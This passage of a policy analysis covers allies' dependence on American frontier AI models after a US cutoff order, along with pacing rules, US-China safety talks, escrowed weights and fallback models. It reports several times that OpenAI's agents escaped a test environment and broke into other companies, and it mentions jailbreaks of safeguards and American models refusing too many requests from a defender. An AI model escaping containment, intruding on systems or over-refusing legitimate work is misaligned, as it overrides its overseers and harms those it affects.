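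If a French lab were three months behind the leader, a rule that made every lab wait 90 days would keep it three months behind. France might ask for an exemption until its lab had caught up. A limit on capability would suit France better, because it would stop the leader first and let the French lab close the gap. The American labs would prefer the 90-day wait. The United States and its allies could therefore agree that AI was moving too fast and still disagree about which rule to adopt.

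The waiting period could also limit allies' access to new models. Anthropic's rule bars the company from using a new model for its own capability research for two weeks, but a foreign lab that bought the model on the first day might be able to start such research immediately. The simplest way to prevent this would be to refuse or delay the sale. A rule meant to slow American companies could then become another reason to keep the best models from an ally that has its own developer. The change might be small, because Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones.

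Finally, someone has to check that labs follow the rules. Amodei wants evaluators to have access like an employee's, similar to the supervisors who work inside some banks. An allied government that had paid for a lab to gain independence from Washington would be unlikely to give American evaluators that much access. It would probably want its own evaluators, and the two countries would then have to agree to trust each other's findings. Britain's AI Security Institute could do this kind of work, but most allies have nothing comparable.

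### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Staff at the leading labs had called for preparations to slow down even before Amodei's essays. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Amodei and employees of London-based Inherent Laboratories. The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the number above 1,200.

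According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories wanted Washington to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. In its response, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI likewise expects the US government to lead the work, with other labs and the open-source community taking part.

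An allied lab would do less harm to this proposal than to a waiting period, because developing the tools doesn't require every lab to slow down. It might even help. Governments will need ways to prove, without exposing the owner's secrets, that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, and a publicly funded lab could agree to test them first. The tools would also have to work across borders from the start, which would make them more useful in any later agreement with China.

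Using the tools is the difficult part. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title. Each lab does better by continuing, even if all of them would be better off slowing down together. A single lab can still pause briefly, as OpenAI did with its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. A long pause would be much harder to keep up alone.

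The September accord at the White House shows that a small group of developers can reach agreement quickly. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. All six are American, and the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. A frontier lab in Germany or Canada could also have signed a voluntary accord, but its own government would have expected a say before the accord became binding.

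### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they now call "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

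The dialogue and the channel are both bilateral, so allies take part in neither. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An ally gets that information only if Washington passes it on, and the same is true of a warning that an AI system has escaped and is attacking computers in several countries.

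An ally with its own frontier lab would have a better claim to join talks between the United States and China. Officials from both countries would want to hear quickly if that lab lost control of a model, and the present emergency channel doesn't let them hear from it directly. They could add the ally to the channel without including it in the wider dialogue. Having a third party on emergency calls would cause little difficulty, but one that joined negotiations on limits could block a deal.

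But the claim is far from certain to succeed. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China might welcome another participant, especially one that sometimes disagreed with Washington, and American officials could object for the same reason.

The United States and China are also recruiting countries for their own AI coalitions. Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) says that the State Department drafted a letter to 35 governments on Pax Silica, warning that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined China's. Kazakhstan has joined both. An ally that wanted to bring the two sides together on safety might have to stay out of China's organisation,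 which would make it a less convincing intermediary.

### Could allied developers make agreement easier?

Supporters of a lab in an allied country can argue that it would help that country's government understand the technology better and give it something to offer in negotiations. A country without a frontier model can't promise to slow one down, and its officials have to judge companies' safety claims without having seen how anyone builds such a model.

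A public lab might also be willing to move more slowly, because it would have no share price to protect. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and they fell below their initial price within weeks. The Straits Times presents the 14-day wait as a sign of conflict between safety and investor pressure. The ministers responsible for a public lab would still want results before an election, though.

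Good practices can spread between labs as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few of these conversations, Amodei writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. An allied lab that was unusually open to inspection could attract cautious researchers and put the same pressure on its competitors. Amodei admits this works less well for a company that isn't in the lead, and Anthropic has an interest in believing it works.

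Independent testing is a weaker reason to want a national developer than it seems, because testers can study foreign models if they have access to them. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards even though no British company had made a comparable model. A domestic lab would guarantee testers at least one frontier model to study, and they could learn general methods from it, but they couldn't use it to find a flaw in Fable 5.

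Allies also have other ways to make themselves necessary to a safety agreement. Any agreement that depends on tracking chips would need help from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential machines, materials and memory. Those governments could ask for a place in the negotiations in return, without adding another developer to restrain. This wouldn't work as well for Canada or Britain, which have less control over the chip supply chain.

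An allied lab would therefore be most useful for coordination if its government committed in advance to the limits it wanted others to accept. France could announce, for example, that its lab would observe a 90-day wait as soon as the American labs did. American companies would then have one less excuse to reject the rule. But this promise would be difficult for a government that had just spent a hundred billion dollars catching up.

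### What a cutoff does to testing and disclosure

A cutoff can damage cooperation, most directly in testing, even if no ally responds by building a model. The June order made no exception for allied governments' safety researchers. If Anthropic applied it strictly, Britain's AI Security Institute would have had to stop working with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until it got a licence.

It isn't clear whether this happened. The Commerce Department's testers examined safeguards that Anthropic developed after the order, so American testing evidently continued while customers had no access. Anthropic's post of 30 June didn't mention the British institute or any other foreign evaluator. That could mean their testing had stopped, or only that Anthropic was writing mainly about its dealings with the American government. Any interruption to work on Fable 5 could have ended by 1 July, when the model returned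 to users worldwide.

There is also no good evidence that allies became less willing to share what they found. Such evidence would be hard to get, because security agencies rarely disclose what they withhold. Diplomatic cooperation appears to have continued, as Britain kept talking to Washington and Anthropic, and the EU joined Pax Silica that same month. Neither fact shows whether a British or French tester would share a serious new jailbreak.

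The tester would have a reason to hesitate before reporting the jailbreak to Washington, because American officials might respond with another order that cut off the tester's own country. Telling only Anthropic wouldn't avoid this, because the company has promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks. The tester could keep quiet until its country's hospitals and banks had prepared for a cutoff, but criminals might find the same flaw in the meantime.

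A developer that saw Amazon's report lead to a shutdown might also decide to let fewer outsiders test its models, or require testers to report only to the developer. Its lawyers might advise against showing a foreign institute how the safeguards work, in case officials treated that as an export of controlled technology.

So far, the public record doesn't show developers becoming more secretive. Anthropic responded to the June episode by inviting outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws. On 21 July, less than six weeks after the order, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped and broken into other companies, a much more serious failure than the one Amazon had found. But OpenAI couldn't count on keeping that secret, because those companies might have disclosed it themselves. The order is more likely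 to discourage reports of flaws that only the developer and one tester know about, and the public can't count those.

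## Can access be made dependable enough to rely on?

Allies would have less reason to build another frontier lab if they could count on the American ones. They have several ways to make access more dependable, from lobbying for new American laws to keeping a spare model ready.

| Measure | Order against one developer | Deliberate cutoff of one ally | Developer's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law requiring notice and review | May delay or narrow it | Little help if officials declare an emergency | No help |
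| Standing licence for allies | Helps if the order respects it and the developer can identify users | No help, because Washington can revoke it | No help |
| Supply contract | No help | No help | Helps |
| Weights held in an allied country | Helps if the holder can use them without American permission | Helps if the ally is willing to defy Washington | Helps if the terms cover it |
| Several suppliers and an open-weight fallback | Helps, perhaps with a weaker model | Helps if the ally has enough compute | Helps |
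| Investment and mutual dependence | Little help | May deter it | May help |

### Would an American law help?

The order of 12 June gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak to Anthropic only verbally. In its statement that night, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

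Five Democratic senators asked for something similar on 3 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, how quickly officials would decide and how the company could appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how they would avoid disrupting allied users.

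A law that answered these questions would have helped in June, when Anthropic and officials disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. With a few days to respond, Anthropic could have shown officials that weaker models wrote the same exploit. But the senators also want the government to act quickly against genuine risks, so any such law would probably have an emergency exception. Officials believed they were facing an emergency in June and would presumably have used it. Also, only the developer would have the right to object, so a hospital in Lyon would depend on Anthropic to argue its case.

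A House bill from April 2026 would treat "is informed" letters more like formal licensing decisions. The letters would expire after 60 days unless the government converted them into something more permanent, according to Congress.wiki's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). This could stop a secret order from continuing indefinitely, but it would not have shortened the June controls, which ended after 18 days. The bill has made no recorded progress since its introduction.

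Other bills would give the government more power over models. One would let it shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Senate negotiators also want the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Allies might even benefit from a safety law that let officials suspend models. Just Security pointed out that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have to issue one-off private directives. Export controls distinguish between Americans and foreigners, while a safety law could suspend a model for everyone and restore it to everyone at the same time. Allies would then have American customers complaining alongside them. But cutoffs might become more common once officials had a tool designed for them.

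Allies can't yet read the rules that could affect their access. A June executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, but by October the administration still hadn't published the resulting framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Exemptions and contracts

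Washington could give allies a standing licence that would let named users keep using a model when an order restricted it for others. It did this for more obviously military technology in 2024, when it exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing as part of the three countries' AUKUS security partnership.

A licence for every British citizen wouldn't have worked in June, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. A licence for registered organisations, such as hospitals, ministries and power companies, would be easier to apply. But the regulation Commerce used in June allows almost none of the usual licence exceptions, so Congress or Commerce would have to change it first. Even then, an official who feared a model might leak through an ally could revoke the licence.

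Congress is considering the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would fast-track chip exports to allies for trusted American companies, according to the advocacy group FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* explains that the chips would have to stay under American ownership and control. An American data centre in Warsaw could therefore get chips more easily, but Poland would still depend on a company that has to obey American orders.

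A contract can protect an ally from a developer's own decisions. It could require a year's notice before the developer withdraws a model, reserve computing capacity for essential services, or penalize the developer for failing to supply them. But it can't make the developer break the law, and supply contracts usually excuse the supplier when a government forbids delivery.

Governments can also make supply agreements with each other. The Pentagon has arrangements with more than a dozen countries under which each side can ask for priority on urgent defence orders. A similar arrangement for AI could help when computing power is scarce. But these arrangements aren't binding, and they deal with which orders are filled first, whereas in June the American government was blocking the supply.

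### Weights abroad and Austria's proposal

A developer could keep a copy of its model's weights in an allied country. It could run the copy there as an ordinary service, or leave it encrypted with a trustee who would release the key if access ended. Companies already use the second arrangement, called *escrow*, to protect themselves if a software supplier goes bankrupt.

Running a model in an allied country does little by itself to make access more dependable. Amazon already serves some of Anthropic's models from European data centres, but it controls the machines and must follow American orders. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes similar worries about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that US-based companies store abroad.

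Escrow would give an ally more independence if the trustee were outside American jurisdiction. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, so the deposit itself could count as an export. But the regulations have no specific category for model weights, because the government abandoned the rule that would have created one. A developer might therefore be able to make the deposit without a licence before an order, but would need one afterwards. The June order also covered re-exports, so a trustee in Vienna could have needed American permission to pass the weights to Tokyo.

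Security officials would have a strong objection to escrow, because whoever ran the weights could remove the classifiers, and Fable 5 without its safeguards is as capable as Mythos 5. The benefit of escrow would also be short-lived. By Raschka's measure, an open-weight model overtook Fable 5 within five months of the cutoff, so an ally could soon have downloaded a better model than its escrowed copy.

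In late June Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen asking EU countries to look together at how Anthropic could set up in the bloc, according to Stanciuc. He offered the company legal certainty, market access and capital. He didn't explain how the EU could bring Anthropic to Europe and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026).

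A European office or data centre wouldn't take Anthropic out of American jurisdiction. Moving its headquarters and becoming a European company would go further, but American export rules also apply to technology of American origin after it leaves the country, so they would still cover the existing models.

Anthropic's best chance of escaping American control would be to move to Europe and then train a new model there. It would still need American chips and the technical knowledge of its American staff, and Washington could restrict both. Washington could also act as soon as Anthropic announced the move, because an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, while relocating a large company takes years. Pröll's offer might appeal to Anthropic, but it gives the Commerce Department no reason to agree.

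If the move succeeded, Japan and Canada would gain less than Austria. They would depend on European export controls instead of American ones, which might be an improvement, but another government would still control their access.

### Several suppliers and a fallback

The cheapest protection is to be ready to switch models. An ally can buy from several developers, keep downloaded copies of open-weight models and design its software to work with any of them.

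Using several American suppliers protects an ally much less against a government order than against one company's problems. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. The chance of losing all three that year is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance of an order covering every American developer, the chance of losing all three rises to about 5%. After such an order, the ally would need an open-weight model or a supplier from another country.

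Switching takes preparation even when the software allows it. A replacement model may misread a hospital's forms or handle an instruction differently, so the hospital needs to test it before an emergency. The hospital also needs computing power to run the replacement. If every user in Europe lost American models on the same evening, they would all try to rent that computing power at once, and most of Europe's cloud companies are American. Governments could reserve capacity on public supercomputers for essential services and practise the switch once or twice a year.

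Some evidence suggests that a fallback can work in a cyber emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, that company used a Chinese model in its investigation because American frontier models refused too many of its requests, according to the senators' letter. The case shows that a defender can get useful help from a model that no American company or official can withdraw, though it doesn't show that the Chinese model was as capable as Mythos 5.

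### Investing in American AI

Some governments try to protect their access by making American AI depend on them. The United Arab Emirates has cheap electricity and ample public money. According to Chatham House, the country has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure and will host OpenAI's first Stargate data centres outside the United States, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. OpenAI would lose computing power if relations broke down.

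This gives Washington a reason not to cut off the Emirates deliberately, but it didn't protect Emirati users in June, because the order made no exception for investors. Europe's lithography machines and South Korea's memory chips share this weakness. They can deter American officials only if those officials consider how an ally will respond, and they apparently didn't consider that in June.

Owning part of an American developer wouldn't solve this problem. An allied government might get profits and perhaps a board seat, but the board would still have to obey American law. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes Google DeepMind as the only leading Western frontier lab outside the United States. Its researchers and offices are in Britain, but an American company owns it and decides where its models run.

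### What Pax Silica promises

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, covers minerals, energy, chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

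The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". But the initiative is non-binding and excludes Canada and Mexico, as critics point out and Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Its main purpose is to reduce dependence on China, so it was unlikely to offer much protection against the United States cutting off access.

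The June cutoff was a good test of whether partners can rely on access, and all six of America's founding partners lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Nine new parties joined the initiative at a summit in Washington on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), while the models were still unavailable. The next day the Commerce Department let American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but no foreign ones.

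Ten countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. They agreed to set up working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security, but did not specify how they would carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Britain, Japan and South Korea signed, but the EU did not. A working group could draft rules for maintaining allies' access during a security scare, but nobody has announced such rules.

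Membership might also limit what allies can build together. The immediate target of the draft State Department letter reported in Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) was China's new AI organisation, which had 29 founding members. But Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so its ban on "duplicative" initiatives could also cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. The State Department wouldn't comment on the draft, so allies can't be sure whether it would object to such a project.

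### Modular sovereignty

Brookings proposes what it calls *modular sovereignty*, which means "preserving agency, choice, and bargaining power at strategically important layers" of AI while accepting dependence at others. Middle powers would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, but each country would control its own applications. These countries would stay in Pax Silica where their interests matched America's and build separate capacity where they didn't.

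The effort would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other areas where buyers care who controls the system. Brookings wants governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in these areas. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so even a small share would give suppliers a large and predictable market. Japanese and South Korean companies could compete for European contracts, and European companies could compete for contracts in Japan and South Korea.

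Under the Brookings proposal, countries that contributed money, data, energy or technology would get corresponding rights to the shared computers and models. The proposal draws partly on Airbus, which had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers committed to buying them. Gaia-X, a European attempt at a shared cloud system, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Brookings suggests starting with a joint project around Noetra, whose first general model is due around 2028.

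### Competing in deployment

The RUSI commentary, by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern, starts from the idea that using AI widely often matters more than having a slightly better model. A shipyard or hospital can get most of the benefit from a near-frontier model if it integrates the model well into its work. Exceptions include some military uses, where a few milliseconds may matter.

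McDonald and colleagues propose a partnership between Britain and Canada, which other allies could join later. The two countries would buy AI systems together, agree common standards and share the cost of testing. They would also fund defence projects close to practical use, try them out in joint war games and make it easier for specialists to move between the two governments.

This plan is much cheaper than building a frontier model and would bring benefits even if access never failed. But it doesn't cover what Britain and Canada would do if they lost the models they were deploying, and a country that uses AI more widely has more to lose in a cutoff.

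The earlier example of a bloc that gains $250 billion a year from AI suggests that this risk is worth taking with a good fallback. If better deployment doubled the gain to $500 billion and the fallback kept 80% of the value, a year-long cutoff would cost $100 billion instead of $50 billion. But the bloc would still get $400 billion from AI that year, compared with $200 billion if it had deployed less. Without a fallback, it would get nothing from AI in either case, and could end up worse off than before it adopted AI if staff had forgotten how to work without it.

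RUSI argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most work. If so, an open-weight model a few months behind should be good enough too, which makes a fallback look more practical.

### Can Washington bind itself?

Modular sovereignty and the deployment plan would both leave allies using some American models, chips or cloud services. Critics can object that no American promise makes these safe to rely on, because the government can go back on it. Congress can repeal a law, presidents have withdrawn from treaties, and the Commerce Department can revoke a licence. Europe went on building Galileo even after Washington stopped degrading GPS signals.

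This is true, but a promise can still make a cutoff slower and harder. The 1958 nuclear agreement required a year's notice to end exchanges of information with Britain. A similar rule for AI would give an ally time to find another supplier. An emergency exception would weaken the rule, though, and would cover actions like the June order.

The objection applies less to modular sovereignty because much of that approach doesn't depend on American promises. Installed chips, downloaded weights and trained staff stay in the country. The approach is weakest when the coalition needs new chips, or if Washington punishes countries for joining. The members would also have to trust one another, and Britain's loss of Galileo's secure service shows that allies other than the United States can change the terms. Brookings proposes making access to shared computers and contracts depend on continued contributions,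 which would give members a reason to stay but couldn't force them to.

The objection is serious for the deployment plan only if Britain and Canada deploy models they can't replace. They could use their shared purchasing to require every supplier of an essential service to show that it can switch to a model the two countries control.

### Sharing ownership

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a way to give allies legal rights in the technology itself, drawing on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran a global system of communications satellites. They think Intelsat is a useful alternative to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because advanced AI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

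Intelsat began in 1964. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and at first owned about 61% of it. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Members also owned the ground stations in their own countries. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that both the United States and its allies did better than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

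An AI organisation with similar rules could require a vote before anyone cut off a member. But if its staff and computers were in the United States, Commerce could still send it an order. Its founding treaty would have to protect it from such orders, and members would probably also want copies of the weights in several countries. American officials who wouldn't exempt G7 allies for 18 days seem unlikely to accept either condition.

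The United States also had a practical reason to share satellites. An international call needed a ground station at each end, so the system was of little use without foreign partners. An American AI company, however, can develop and sell a model without giving foreign governments any ownership. Allies would have to offer something else in return for a stake, such as money, electricity or parts of the chip supply chain.

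Intelsat's members owned it jointly but still wanted their own systems. They had to consult the organisation before setting up a separate international network, to avoid causing it serious economic harm. When France and Germany needed a launch for their Symphonie communications satellites, the United States would provide one only if they didn't use the satellites commercially. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979.
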